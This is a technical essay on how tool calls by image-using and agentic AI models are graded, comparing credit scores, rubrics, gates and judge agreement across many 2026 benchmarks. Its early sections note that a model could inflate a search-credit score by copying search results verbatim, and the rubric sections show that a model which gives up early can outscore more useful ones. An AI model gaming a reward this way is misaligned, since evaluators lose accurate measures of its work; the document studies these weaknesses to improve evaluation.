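This can go wrong even when the model follows the written rules. One question asked for the second equation in a column, which was 6 + 1 = 7. The model trained with TAR answered directly, as the rules recommend for text in an image, but read 7 + 2 = 9 from the row above. The model trained only for correct answers used an image search and answered correctly. The first model's mistake was in reading the picture, so it would be unfair to call its direct answer a bad decision about tools.

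### Needed evidence or an echo?

A high credit score shows that the response depends on the trace, but the trace includes the model's reasoning as well as the search results. Suppose a model recognises a totem pole, writes "this is a totem pole" in its reasoning, searches anyway and then repeats the phrase in its answer. Removing the trace also removes that note, so the answer may become less likely even if the search added nothing. TAR removes the calls, results and reasoning together, whereas the with-and-without study tested calls and results separately.

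The wording of the response also affects the score, which averages over every token. Suppose a search supplies two tokens of a 20-token response, and their probabilities halve without the trace while the others stay the same. *D* is only 0.07, so the model receives a penalty for a useful search. If the response had five tokens, the same two would give a *D* of 0.24 and no penalty. A model could also raise its score by quoting search results at length.

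Xu and colleagues anticipated this problem and give no bonus for a high score, because a bonus would encourage extra calls and word-for-word copying. Copying can still lift a search over the threshold, though. During the 9B model's training, the share of correct searches that incurred a penalty fell from 19.76% to 0.66%, and the average *D* rose from 0.305 to 0.450. Xu and colleagues interpret these changes as the gradual removal of weakly supported searches. But the number of correct attempts with a search rose from 1,230 to 1,977 per training step, so the model wasn't simply searching less. It may have searched more usefully, or learned to write answers that stay closer to the trace.

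They also tested the measure against behaviour by taking 322 correct trajectories with a search, removing the final responses and having the models answer again 16 times with the trace and 16 times without it. Larger values of *v* correlated weakly with larger losses of accuracy (0.21 and 0.25 for the two models). Only 16 trajectories had a *D* below 0.15, but even on those, removing the trace lowered accuracy by an average of 55 points for one model and 60 for the other. This small sample suggests that many low-scoring traces were useful.

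Comparing the two probabilities may not be necessary. When Xu and colleagues trained the 9B model using only the probability of the response without the trace, it reached 53.16% accuracy with a search rate of 77.83%, almost the same as with TAR. Much of the credit score therefore reflects how predictable the answer was from the question and image. This helps judge whether a search was needed, but it doesn't measure what the search found.

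The score also doesn't test whether the evidence is about the right subject. A model that mistakes one university's arena for another and faithfully reports what it finds could get a high *D*. TAR avoids rewarding this mistake only because it also checks the final answer against a reference.

The measure is good enough for training, where errors can average out over thousands of attempts, but it is too unreliable to grade a single search. Blocking a call is a more direct test. Xu and colleagues ran 300 pairs of attempts that were identical up to the first call, then allowed the call in one and blocked it in the other. Accuracy was 45.67% with the call and 38.67% without it. The outcome differed in 17% of the pairs, so blocking the call made a right answer wrong in about 12% of pairs and a wrong answer right in about 5%. Some of these changes may be due to chance.

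To tell whether retrieved documents provide useful evidence or the model is just repeating them, an evaluator can also change what the search returns. IG-Search, one of the methods that Xu and colleagues compare with TAR, measures how much more likely the correct answer becomes with the retrieved documents than with random ones. Because IG-Search scores the reference answer rather than the model's response, a model can't raise its score by copying from the documents. The method rewards good queries but doesn't discourage needless ones, and models trained with it still searched on more than 95% of questions.

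## Labels and point scales for single calls: ToolTurns and Agent Seer

Some graders label or score every call separately. *ToolTurns* sorts calls into three categories, and *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) uses a set of scores from 0 to 10. Both schemes were designed for general tool use, not for images, but they are still useful for judging image tools because their instructions explain how to grade individual calls and how heavily to penalize each kind of mistake.

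### Three labels for every call

ToolTurns has 2,620 text conversations in which a model uses tools such as sports databases and phone catalogues. Each begins with a vague request and continues with two follow-ups. OpenAI's GPT-OSS judges five aspects of every conversation. For the aspect called relevance, it decides whether the task needed tools at all and then labels each call:

- **appropriate**: clearly needed and suited to the task, even if it returned an error or nothing useful
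- **questionable**: related to the task, but weakly justified, under-specified, uncertain or only partly aligned with it
- **unnecessary**: not needed, or mismatched to the task

The judge must disregard what a call returned, even though its input includes the tools' results and the final answer. The *Toolcompass* judge, by contrast, is never given the final outcome.

Other schemes deliberately judge calls in hindsight. The judge in *ET-Agent* (2026) has the correct answer and counts a call as redundant if the model never used its result. The judge in *CARE-PO* (2026) has the correct answer and the whole trajectory, and counts a call as redundant if the model could have dropped it or merged it with a neighbouring call. By that standard, only 5 of the 20 calls in one trajectory advanced the task. A judge following the ToolTurns instructions might have excused some of the other 15 as reasonable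 attempts.

When the ToolTurns judge is uncertain how to classify a call, it must choose "questionable", so that label covers both weak calls and calls the judge couldn't assess. For example, a judge that can't see the photos can't check an image index, so it might label a good zoom "questionable". With a separate "cannot tell" label, a developer would know whether to improve the model or give the judge more information. The middle label in Toolcompass, "useful trialing", by contrast, describes the call itself. Three people who independently checked 200 of those labels had an agreement rate of 82%.

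ToolTurns has no separate label for arguments. The judge considers whether they fit the request as part of relevance. If a model zooms in on the wrong photo, the judge could label the call "questionable" because it is partly aligned with the task, or "unnecessary" because it is mismatched. Neither label would show that the model chose the right tool but gave it the wrong image index.

*Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), which trains agents that work with images, has a similar gap. It sorts unnecessary calls into four groups: repeated calls, calls aimed at the wrong goal, calls made with the wrong tool, and calls that returned evidence the model didn't use. A call that fits several groups goes into the first one listed, so a repeated zoom on the wrong photo would count only as a repeat.

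### From labels to a score

The ToolTurns judge gives each aspect one of five scores: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. No formula connects these scores to the labels. If three calls are appropriate and one is questionable, the judge could describe them as mostly appropriate (0.75) or mixed (0.5). The relevance instructions don't include the rule, used for the other four aspects, that the judge must choose the lower score when unsure.

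Software then combines the five scores using fixed weights. The last column of the table shows how the instructions apply to a conversation in which the model needed tools but never called one, assuming it asked the user to clarify the vague request and didn't pretend that its answer came from a tool.

| Aspect | What the judge checks | Weight | Score with no calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The model reports and interprets tool results accurately | 0.30 | 1 |
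| Consistency | It doesn't contradict facts it took from tools earlier | 0.20 | 1 |
| Relevance | The calls are needed and suit the task | 0.20 | 0 |
| Efficiency | The model makes as few calls as possible, in a sensible order | 0.20 | 1 |
| Adaptability | It responds well to errors and unclear requests | 0.10 | 1 |

The total is 0.80, higher than the average for seven of the nine models tested, although the model failed to do what the task required. The relevance instructions give 0 for making no calls when tools were needed, but the efficiency instructions give 1 "even if tools should have been used". The other three aspects also get full marks.

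The name "correctness" is also misleading for a grader interested in arguments, because this aspect covers how the model uses the tool's result. A model that zooms in on the wrong photo but accurately reports what that photo shows loses no points for correctness.

### Fewest calls, highest score

ToolTurns separately judges whether the model fully resolved each of the user's three requests. The models rank very differently on this measure of success than on the rubric, with a correlation of only 0.23 between the two rankings (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship). The table shows five of the nine models.

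| Model | Calls per conversation | Efficiency | Rubric total | Requests resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.6 | 0.696 | 0.817 | 56.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.2 | 0.604 | 0.809 | 69.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.6 | 0.529 | 0.759 | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.6 | 0.433 | 0.646 | 57.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.4 | 0.439 | 0.685 | 67.9% |

GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest calls and had the highest rubric total, but it came second to last on success. It handled 28.3% of opening requests without calling a tool and resolved only 44.3% of those. GLM-5.2 made the most calls and came second on success.

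The efficiency instructions are meant to be fairer than a simple count of calls. They excuse retries after a failed or unclear result, and well-motivated calls that return nothing useful. However, the judge's form has no field for the second group. The published averages suggest that these exceptions made little difference, since ranking the models by efficiency gives almost the same order as ranking them by fewest calls, with a correlation of 0.97.

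Leaving efficiency out of the total puts Claude Opus 4.8 first, ahead of GPT-5.4-mini, and raises the correlation between the rubric and success from 0.23 to about 0.52. Much of the original disagreement comes from GPT-5.4-mini. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.64 even with efficiency included. The rubric is therefore more informative than the 0.23 correlation suggests, though it fails badly for a model that gives up early.

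In one conversation, a user asked about the Samsung Galaxy S23, but the phone catalogue returned a list of brands that stopped at Lenovo. GPT-5.4-mini requested the list again, got the same result and gave up. It did much the same for both follow-ups. It scored 0.925 on the rubric, although it resolved none of the three requests. Claude Opus 4.8 guessed at brand numbers, got unusable records, told the user that the catalogue was unreliable and described the phone from its own knowledge. It resolved all three requests but scored 0.60, with only 0.25 for relevance.

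The success judgements aren't always right either. In another conversation, a time-zone tool overlooked daylight saving time. Opus gave the user the correct time, but the judge marked the request as failed because the answer didn't match the tool's output.

### Agent Seer: separate scores and cascading penalties

Karumuri and colleagues at Apple developed their scoring scheme to check automatically generated test scenarios. Each scenario contains a user's request and the calls an agent should make in response. The results therefore measure how well Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote the scenarios, not how well agents perform. The same scheme could also grade an agent's calls.

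A model judge gives scores from 0 to 10 in four areas:

- **Need**: whether the task required a tool.
- **Choice**: whether the tools suit the task, are the most specific ones available and cover the whole request.
- **Order**: whether the sequence is logical, respects dependencies and is efficient. This is left out when there is only one call.
- **Arguments**: whether the required arguments are present, and whether their names, values, types and formats are correct. A sixth score, relevancy, checks for arguments that the schema doesn't allow.

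Software scales the scores from 0 to 1, averages them within each area and then averages the areas. The judge also scores overuse, meaning redundant calls, but this doesn't affect the total or the model's ranking because Karumuri and colleagues consider it less important than whether a tool was needed at all. If a question requires one zoom and the model makes four, the need score can still be perfect, but a developer can see the redundancy in the overuse score.

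The argument scores depend on one another. If a value is wrong enough to score 3 or less, the judge must also lower the scores for type, format and relevancy. If an argument name is wrong or a required argument is missing, the judge must lower the scores for value, type and format.

Suppose a model zooms in on image 2 when the sign is in image 1. The next table compares independent and cascading scores for this call, assuming that each lowered score is zero.

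| Argument score | Independent | Cascading |
|---|---|---|
| Required arguments are present | 10 | 10 |
| Name | 10 | 10 |
| Value | 0 | 0 |
| Type | 10 | 0 |
| Format | 10 | 0 |
| Relevancy | 10 | 0 |
| **Average, scaled to 0–1** | **0.83** | **0.33** |

The cascade leaves only two of the six scores at full marks. The low total is justified, and 0.83 would be far too high, because the call enlarged the wrong photo and its neat formatting didn't help the user.

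But the cascade also makes the individual scores wrong. The type was correct, since the schema requires a whole number and the value was 2. A developer who saw a type score of zero might look for a formatting fault that doesn't exist.

It also can make a one-point difference in a judge's rating matter too much. Suppose a crop box catches only part of the sign, and the judge is unsure whether to give its value a 3 or a 4. A 4, with full marks elsewhere, gives the arguments a score of 0.90, but a 3 triggers the cascade and reduces the score to 0.38.

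The full cascade was probably uncommon. Of the 391 records that Karumuri and colleagues graded, 240 had an imperfect value score, but only 46 had an imperfect type score. In at least 194 cases, the judge found a fault in a value and still gave full marks for type. Most of these faults may have been too small to trigger the cascade, or the judge may have ignored the instruction, which no software enforces. The scores don't show how many of the 46 type faults were real.

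Wrong or imprecise values were by far the most common argument fault, and a second judge from a different company found the same pattern. The near-perfect scores for need are much less informative because the scenarios were written to require tools.

### Grading the tool apart from its arguments

*FinToolSyn* (Huang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on financial questions and uses separate instructions to grade the choice of tools and the arguments. The judge of tool choice must ignore errors in argument values. It starts from 10 points and deducts 4 for each part of the request that no call covers, 2 for each irrelevant call, and 2 in total for inefficient or repetitive calls. If the model misses the main purpose of the request, the score is 0.

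The judge that scores arguments must assume that the model chose the right tool, even if a better one was available. It gives 0 to a stock ticker for the wrong company and full marks to "AAPL" when the user wrote "Apple". A similar rule would suit image indexes.

By contrast, the judge in *ASTRA* (2026), a method for training tool-using agents, gives each call 1 if it was necessary and 0 if it was redundant, and it counts calls with incorrect arguments as redundant. A zoom on the wrong photo and a second zoom on the right one would therefore both get 0. Huang and colleagues' separation gives a developer much more useful information, because fixing the first error means getting the model to choose its image more carefully, and fixing the second means getting it to stop sooner.

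Separating the choice of tool from the correctness of its arguments is harder with images. The judge of tool choice may use arguments only to tell apart several calls to the same tool. If a user wants the weather in two cities, for example, the arguments show which city each call covers. An image index similarly shows which image each call covers. Suppose a user asks about a sign in photo 1 and a receipt in photo 3, and the model zooms in on photo 3 twice while looking for the sign. The judge could treat one zoom as a good choice of tool with a wrong argument, or decide that no call covered the sign and deduct 4 points. An evaluator would need to add a rule, such as using the model's stated purpose to decide which part of the request a call was meant to cover.

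### Averages, caps and gates

Averaging allows strengths in one area to make up for a failure in another. A gate doesn't, because failing it sets the whole score to zero. Huang and colleagues use both. A response scores zero if its format is invalid, it calls a tool that doesn't exist, or its arguments break the schema. Otherwise, each call receives

call score = 0.3 × argument selection + 0.7 × average value score

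and the response receives

total = (0.4 × tool choice + 0.6 × average call score) × 10

where every score runs from 0 to 10. If a zoom's only argument is a wrong image index, the call score is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3. The total is (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 3) × 10 = 58 out of 100.

The next table shows that call's grade under several rules, assuming the call needed the zoom tool and had no other fault. The harmonic mean is an average that gives more weight to low scores.

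| Rule | Score (0–1) |
|---|---|
| Karumuri and colleagues, without the cascade | 0.94 |
| Karumuri and colleagues, with the cascade | 0.78 |
| The same scores, combined by harmonic mean | 0.60 |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.58 |
| Lowest of Karumuri and colleagues' area scores, with the cascade | 0.33 |
| *ASTRA* | 0 |

Even with the cascade, the ordinary average gives 0.78 to a call that enlarged the wrong photo, because full marks for need and choice offset the bad argument. Adding correct arguments can make the error count for even less. If the call also had a correct crop setting, its total under Huang and colleagues' formula would rise from 58 to 79, even though it would still enlarge the wrong photo.

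Their gates miss this error because image 2 exists and its index has the right type. They catch badly formatted calls, which constrained sampling can now largely prevent. A gate on the value of the image index would make more sense for grading image tools.

A gate can also be too severe. If a model zooms in on the wrong photo but then corrects the mistake, a score of zero for the whole response would be unfair. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses a compromise called a blocker. A response that fails an essential criterion can still earn partial credit, up to a limit such as 0.60.

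A cap on each call's argument score would serve the cascade's purpose without making the individual scores false. The judge would record that the type, format and name were correct and the value was wrong, and software would limit the argument score to, say, 0.33. Scores would still jump sharply for borderline crop boxes, so the cap should apply only to clear errors such as a wrong image index.

How scores are combined matters less for ranking. When Karumuri and colleagues replaced their ordinary average with the lowest area score, the overall result fell from 0.911 to 0.781, but the order of the seven tool collections they tested barely changed. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) also found that weighting the same judgements differently did not consistently improve accuracy, and concluded that the design of the criteria matters more. However, it compared different weighted totals, not averages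 with gates. The difference between 0.78 and 0 is important when deciding whether one response is acceptable.

### Should extra calls lower a quality score?

The case for counting economy is strongest when a model can gain by making more calls. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), a training method, gives credit for each required step that the model completes. Without a penalty, extra calls could only help, because each is another chance to match a required step. The method therefore sets a budget above the number of calls in the reference and subtracts

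α × max(0, calls − budget) / budget

where α sets the strength of the penalty. A task with four reference calls has a budget of six, so two extra calls cost nothing and nine calls cost half of α. This leaves room for a sensible check, unlike Agent-X's tool precision.

Users may not care about the number of calls for its own sake. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark of efficient tool use, compared its efficiency score with people's preferences between pairs of responses. When the responses took different numbers of conversational turns, the score predicted which one people preferred 90.6% of the time. On the 22 pairs that differed only in tool calls, votes split evenly between the response with more calls and the one with fewer. The sample is small, and people might choose differently if they had to pay for each call or wait for it to finish.

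Making fewer calls is a real advantage, but it doesn't justify ranking GPT-5.4-mini above a model that resolves more requests. Yan and colleagues reward efficiency only when the answer is correct, so that a model can't improve its score by stopping early. Evaluators could do the same by publishing the average number of calls for successful responses next to the success rate. Huang and colleagues include economy in the total score but give it little weight. They deduct at most 8 points out of 100 for repetitive calls, compared with 42 for a wrong image index that is the call's only argument. This balance is reasonable for image tools, because looking at the wrong photo can lead to a wrong answer, while looking at the right one twice wastes a little time.

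## Why graders disagree

Two graders can mark the same tool call differently because one made a mistake or because they apply different standards. A more capable grader makes fewer mistakes, but only a clearer rubric can settle a difference in standards. Researchers often report how much graders agree but seldom report why they disagree, so the explanations are less certain than the agreement figures.

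### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is misleading when most responses deserve the same verdict. If 90 of 100 responses deserve a pass, a judge that passes everything will agree with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Ma and colleagues compared MM-ToolSandBox's model judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 trajectories.

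| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: pass | 32 | 12 | 44 |
| Experts: fail | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

Observed agreement is (32 + 54) / 100 = 0.86. If both sides had handed out passes at random, at the rates in the table, they would both have passed a trajectory 0.44 × 0.34 = 0.150 of the time and both failed it 0.56 × 0.66 = 0.370 of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.519 before rounding, and

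κ = (0.860 − 0.519) / (1 − 0.519) = 0.709

A second judge in the same study graded the simulated user. It agreed with a human annotator on 77 of 100 trajectories, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.14. The annotator had passed 90 of the 100, so the two would have agreed on 73% by chance alone. The judge caught only four of the ten that the annotator failed.

### How close the judge came to the experts

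The three experts independently graded 20 trajectories from each of five model configurations. They had the same information as the judge but did not see its verdicts. Pairs of experts agreed on 89% of trajectories on average, with a kappa of 0.782. Ma and colleagues treat this kappa as a ceiling and describe the judge's 0.709 as close to it.

The comparison makes the judge look slightly better than it was. The figure of 0.782 compares one expert with another, and both make mistakes, while the judge's figure compares it with a majority vote, which cancels out some of those mistakes. The published agreement rate implies that the experts were unanimous on 84 trajectories and split two to one on 16. The average expert therefore differed from the majority on about five trajectories, while the judge differed on 14. These counts favor the experts a little, since each expert's vote helped form the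 majority, but the judge was probably still less reliable than a single expert.

### Strict and lenient judges

Ma and colleagues tested four models as judges on the same 100 trajectories. The false-positive rate is the share of trajectories the experts failed that the judge passed, and the false-negative rate is the share the experts passed that the judge failed.

| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Passed |
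|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 0.741 | 17.9% | 6.8% | 51% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86% | 0.709 | 3.6% | 27.3% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 0.677 | 16.1% | 15.9% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 0.578 | 3.6% | 40.9% | 28% |

The Qwen and Claude judges have almost the same kappa but tend to make opposite mistakes. Qwen wrongly passed 10 trajectories and wrongly failed 3, while Claude wrongly passed 2 and wrongly failed 12. Ma and colleagues chose Claude because a pass from it is more trustworthy. Gemini would have been a better choice than either for estimating the overall success rate. It made more mistakes, but they nearly cancelled out, so it passed 46% of trajectories, close to the experts' 44%.

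*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) compared six model judges with people on 128 trajectories from agents that operate a phone. GPT-5.4 was the strictest judge here too. It wrongly failed 27 trajectories and wrongly passed one, for a kappa of 0.51. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini reached 0.77, so a stronger model isn't always a better judge.

### Why rankings survive when scores move

If a judge makes mistakes at the same rates for every model, then

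measured success = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × true success

where FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates, and "true" means according to the experts. Suppose two models truly succeed on 50% and 40% of tasks. The Claude judge would report about 38% and 31%, and the Qwen judge about 56% and 48%. The scores differ a lot, but both judges put the same model first.

Ma and colleagues found roughly this when they had three judges grade the full benchmark. The judges put the models in almost the same order, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. The table shows success rates in percent for six of the ten models.

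| Model tested | Claude judge | Gemini judge | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 48.8 | 53.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.5 | 46.4 | 47.2 |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 34.9 | 39.5 | 47.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 33.7 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| GLM 4.6V | 19.0 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 11.6 | 15.1 | 21.3 |

Claude 4.5 Opus ranks first under every judge, but the main finding, that even the best model fails most scenarios, depends on using the Claude judge. Solving the formula for true success gives Opus about 65% from the Claude judge's score, 55% from Gemini's and 54% from Qwen's, all above half. The estimates differ because 100 trajectories are too few to measure the error rates precisely, and the rates may vary by model.

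Rankings are less reliable when a judge treats some models differently. The Qwen judge scored Qwen models an average of 6.8 points higher than the Gemini judge did, but other models only 1.3 points higher. This erased GPT-5.4's lead of almost seven points over Qwen 3.5-27B. General leniency towards weak models doesn't explain the pattern, since GLM 4.6V is also weak and gained nothing. Favouritism is the simpler explanation, but without experts' verdicts for each family of models, we can't rule out that the Qwen judge was right about some of these trajectories and the Gemini judge was wrong.

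Other judges showed no such favouritism. Compared with the Gemini judge, the Claude judge lowered scores by nearly the same amount for Claude models (3.9 points) and other models (4.2 points). In iOSWorld, the GPT-5.4 Mini judge passed fewer GPT trajectories than a Gemini judge did but more from Claude Opus 4.6, so if anything it was stricter with its own family. Evaluators therefore need to test each judge for bias rather than assume that it favours its own family.

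A judge's accuracy can also vary with the model it grades. When Jang and colleagues extended their check to other agents, kappa fell from 0.77 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.60 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.49 for Gemini 3 Flash. The two new samples had only 32 trajectories each, so part of the drop may be due to chance.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic about rankings in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. They collected people's verdicts on 931 trajectories from phone agents and found that a judge that gets 10% to 15% of the trajectories wrong can substantially change the agents' ranking. Judges with higher overall accuracy ranked the agents more faithfully, but having a higher share of correct passes did not improve the ranking. Choosing a strict judge, as Ma and colleagues did, therefore makes each pass more believable without making the ranking more reliable.

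### Agreement on finer questions

Graders may agree less when the questions are more detailed, but a verdict on a whole response gives a developer little information about individual calls. In *ToolTurns*, the model judge and people agreed with a kappa of 0.68 on whether the model had resolved a request, and a weighted kappa of 0.53 on the five aspects of quality, such as relevance and efficiency.

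The weighted kappa used here is quadratic, meaning it penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. On a five-level scale, scores one level apart count a sixteenth as much as scores at opposite ends. Agreement was only moderate even though this measure gives little weight to small disagreements. The two kappas aren't strictly comparable, because one is for a yes-or-no verdict and the other for a scale. A single figure for five aspects also can't show whether graders agreed more on some aspects than on others.

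In iOSWorld, people and the judge agreed less on individual criteria, such as whether the agent had opened the right app, than on whole tasks. Kappa was 0.69 for the 1,094 criteria and 0.77 for tasks. Jang and colleagues attribute the lower figure to higher chance agreement, because the agent met about two-thirds of the criteria, but this explains only about a third of the gap. The rest comes from lower raw agreement, which was 86% for criteria and 89% for tasks.

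Agreement with the judge varied less between annotators for criteria than for whole tasks. The four annotators' kappas ranged from 0.67 to 0.72 for criteria and from 0.64 to 0.92 for tasks. The annotator with the lowest kappa for tasks had the highest for criteria. Jang and colleagues infer that people mostly differ over borderline tasks, where the agent met nearly all the criteria, rather than over the criteria themselves. This is plausible, but the smaller task samples may also explain some of the variation. Each annotator graded more than 200 criteria but only 26 to 47 tasks, and two more disagreements would have lowered the highest task kappa from 0.92 to below 0.8.

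Disagreement also varied with the type of criterion. The judge and the annotators agreed in all 27 cases involving taps and selections, but that is too few to prove that the judge is perfect at these. They disagreed on about 13% of criteria for searching and filtering, and on 15% of those for reporting an answer. Similarly, agreement in VisualToolBench was higher on objective criteria than on subjective ones.

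Judging the trajectory in steps gave worse results. Jang and colleagues tried a judge that saw one screenshot at a time and counted a criterion as met if any screenshot seemed to show it. Its agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.61 for tasks and 0.51 for criteria. It wrongly accepted 188 criteria, compared with 79 for the judge that saw the whole trajectory. A task can have up to 50 screenshots, and a mistaken "yes" on any one of them is enough to pass a criterion. Agentic-MME's rule that any one returned image can pass a checkpoint has the same weakness.

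### Labels for every step

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can agree about single steps when they have detailed rules. The benchmark tests agents that operate a desktop computer. A language model divided each task into subgoals, and people corrected the list where necessary. Annotators then answered four questions about every step: which subgoal it targeted, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. A reviewer answered the same questions before seeing the annotator's labels.

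The table gives the kappa between annotators and reviewers, then the macro-F1 scores of the reviewers and of the best model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 100 here and weights "yes" and "no" answers equally, so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common answer.

| Question | Kappa between people | Reviewers | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal did the step target? | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
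| Was the subgoal feasible? | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Did the step make progress? | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge nearly matched people at identifying what the agent was trying to do and whether it had finished, but did much worse at judging feasibility and progress. People also agreed least on these two questions, which Wang and colleagues suspect are more subjective. For example, a subgoal can look impossible until someone finds the right option in a submenu, and graders could disagree about whether a step counts as progress if it adds both a feature and a bug to a program.

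GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on feasibility with maximum reasoning (61.9) than with no reasoning (67.5). It also labelled fewer steps infeasible with maximum reasoning, 5.1% compared with 9.7%, while people labelled 15.3% infeasible.

The high agreement between people took a lot of work. The vendor tested and trained the annotators, removed every task whose goal wasn't perfectly clear, and sent work back if a reviewer disagreed with more than 5% of the steps. Annotators needed 5 to 20 hours per task. The study had no comparison group without these measures, so it can't show which of them helped.

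iOSWorld and OSWorld-Pro study agents that tap and click on phone and computer screens. A tap resembles a crop box because both specify a position in an image, but neither study measured agreement on whether a model chose the right photo, drew a good crop or wrote a good search query.

### Need, choice and arguments

No published study appears to report human agreement on need, choice of tool and arguments separately for the same calls. Karumuri and colleagues use a model to score all three, so a team could measure human agreement by having several people grade the same records.

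The nearest evidence comes from *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), which labels what tool-using agents do at each point in a trajectory and compares the labels from two annotation contexts. The labels attached to tool calls matched in all 185 cases. The least consistent label, for taking a parameter from a record, accounted for half of all unmatched labels. One context used it 27 times and the other 22, with 20 matches, for an agreement of 2 × 20 / (27 + 22) = 0.816.

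This suggests that graders will easily agree on which tool a model called, and less easily on where an argument came from. These labels only describe what the agent did. Whether an argument was correct is a separate judgement, and probably a harder one when the value comes from a photograph.

### Judging in advance or afterwards

No study seems to have counted how often each cause of disagreement occurs when graders judge tool calls. The causes below are inferences from the rubrics and the coffee-shop example, and the studies test only some of the remedies.

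Suppose two graders decide whether each coffee-shop call was needed, leaving its arguments aside. One judges in advance and the other afterwards.

| Call | Needed, judged in advance | Needed, judged afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1: zoom on the legible price list | No | No |
| 2: zoom on the receipt, looking for the sign | Yes | No |
| 3: zoom on the sign | Yes | No |
| 4: search for the opening hours | Yes | Yes |

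They agree on two calls out of four. Chance agreement is 0.375, so their kappa is only 0.2, although neither has made a mistake.

Graders would disagree less if the rubric specified whether to judge a tool call by the information available when the model made it or by its outcome, or asked for both judgements in separate fields. Evaluators who want the first kind of judgement should also hide the later steps from the grader, because it is hard to ignore an outcome one has already seen.

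*AdaVDR* offers some evidence that graders can apply a clear standard consistently. Three annotators scored each call afterwards as 0, 0.5 or 1, and they could see how the model responded when the call was bypassed. Their majority label matched the credit used in training for 92% to 98% of calls, depending on the tool. These percentages don't correct for chance agreement, and a majority label doesn't show disagreements among the annotators.

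### Tolerance for double-checking

Graders may also disagree about call 1 because they value checking differently. One may think the zoom was pointless because the price was already legible, while another may think it was a sensible precaution before quoting the price.

*RideWay* provides the best evidence that graders disagree more about tool calls than about conversation length. Two annotators agreed on the better response in all 17 pairs that differed in the number of conversational turns, but in 78.3% of the 23 pairs that differed only in tool calls (kappa 0.658). The benchmark also has an efficiency formula, and its agreement with each annotator was much lower (kappas of 0.179 and 0.377). A count of calls can't show whether an extra call protected the user's goal or wasted effort.

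A written rule can make graders more consistent. Under OSWorld-Pro's rules, checking something that the agent has already confirmed is not progress. A check can count if it reveals that the previous approach was wrong or changes what the agent does next. Annotators can apply this rule easily, and their kappa for progress was 0.869. But high agreement doesn't show that the rule is fair. Whether a check counts depends on its result, so if two checks are equally sensible, only the one that happens to find a problem counts as progress.

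A better rule for image tools would depend on how doubtful the first reading was. Graders would accept a second look at a blurred price, whatever it showed, but not at a clear one. They would still disagree about borderline photos, but only about how legible the photo is, which they can check by looking at it.

### Crops and queries that are partly right

Suppose the shop sign is 200 pixels wide, and the model draws a crop box of the same size but 60 pixels too far to the right. The box contains 70% of the sign, and this overlap is 54% of the total area covered by the sign and the box. A grader who requires 50% overlap would pass the crop, but one who requires the whole name would fail it, because "Marlow's Coffee" might read "ow's Coffee".

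Graders can avoid this dispute by checking whether the returned image shows the name, since that was the purpose of the crop. Agentic-MME's checkpoints work this way, and its model judges and human experts gave similar average scores, which is encouraging.

Search queries cause a similar problem. "Marlow's Coffee Leeds Sunday opening hours" and "is Marlow's in Leeds open on Sunday" should both pass, but a grader with only the first as a reference may mark the second down for leaving out "Coffee" and "hours". MM-ToolSandBox's judge accepts reasonable paraphrases of text such as emails, and fails a text only if its meaning or a key fact is wrong. A rubric for queries could likewise list the facts a query needs, here the shop's name, the town and the day, so that graders check those instead of the overall wording. VisualToolBench's higher agreement on objective criteria supports this approach,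 though nobody appears to have tested it on queries.

### Misreadings by the grader

A grader can misread the photo just as the model can. If both read "Marlow's" as "Harlow's", the grader will pass a query about the wrong shop. Two graders that misread the name the same way will agree with each other, so high agreement between model graders doesn't rule out a misreading.

The most direct remedy is to give the grader a transcription of the sign that a person has checked. Without one, image quality matters. Wang and colleagues studied phone agents and gave judges 12, 48 or 192 screenshots while keeping the total number of pixels the same. GPT-5-mini judged 90.3%, 90.8% and 86.7% of trajectories correctly, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B judged 86.7%, 85.7% and 82.5% correctly. Both did worse with many tiny images than with fewer legible ones. An evaluator with a limited budget should probably send the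 judge only the relevant photos and crops, at a readable size.

Graders can also struggle to work out where a set of coordinates falls in an image. OSWorld-Pro draws each click on the screenshot for both human and model judges, though it doesn't measure how much the drawings help. An evaluator could draw crop boxes the same way, which would make a box around the wrong part of a photo obvious.

### Missing context

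A grader who knows that the search tool uses the user's location may accept the query in call 4, which looks inadequate to a grader who doesn't. Call 2 can look like a correct zoom on a receipt unless the grader sees the model's reasoning, which shows that it was looking for the sign.

In ToolTurns, the judge of task success sees only the tool results for the current request. If a model answers a follow-up question using something it found earlier, the judge may mark the answer as made up. The paper acknowledges this problem but doesn't measure how many verdicts it changed.

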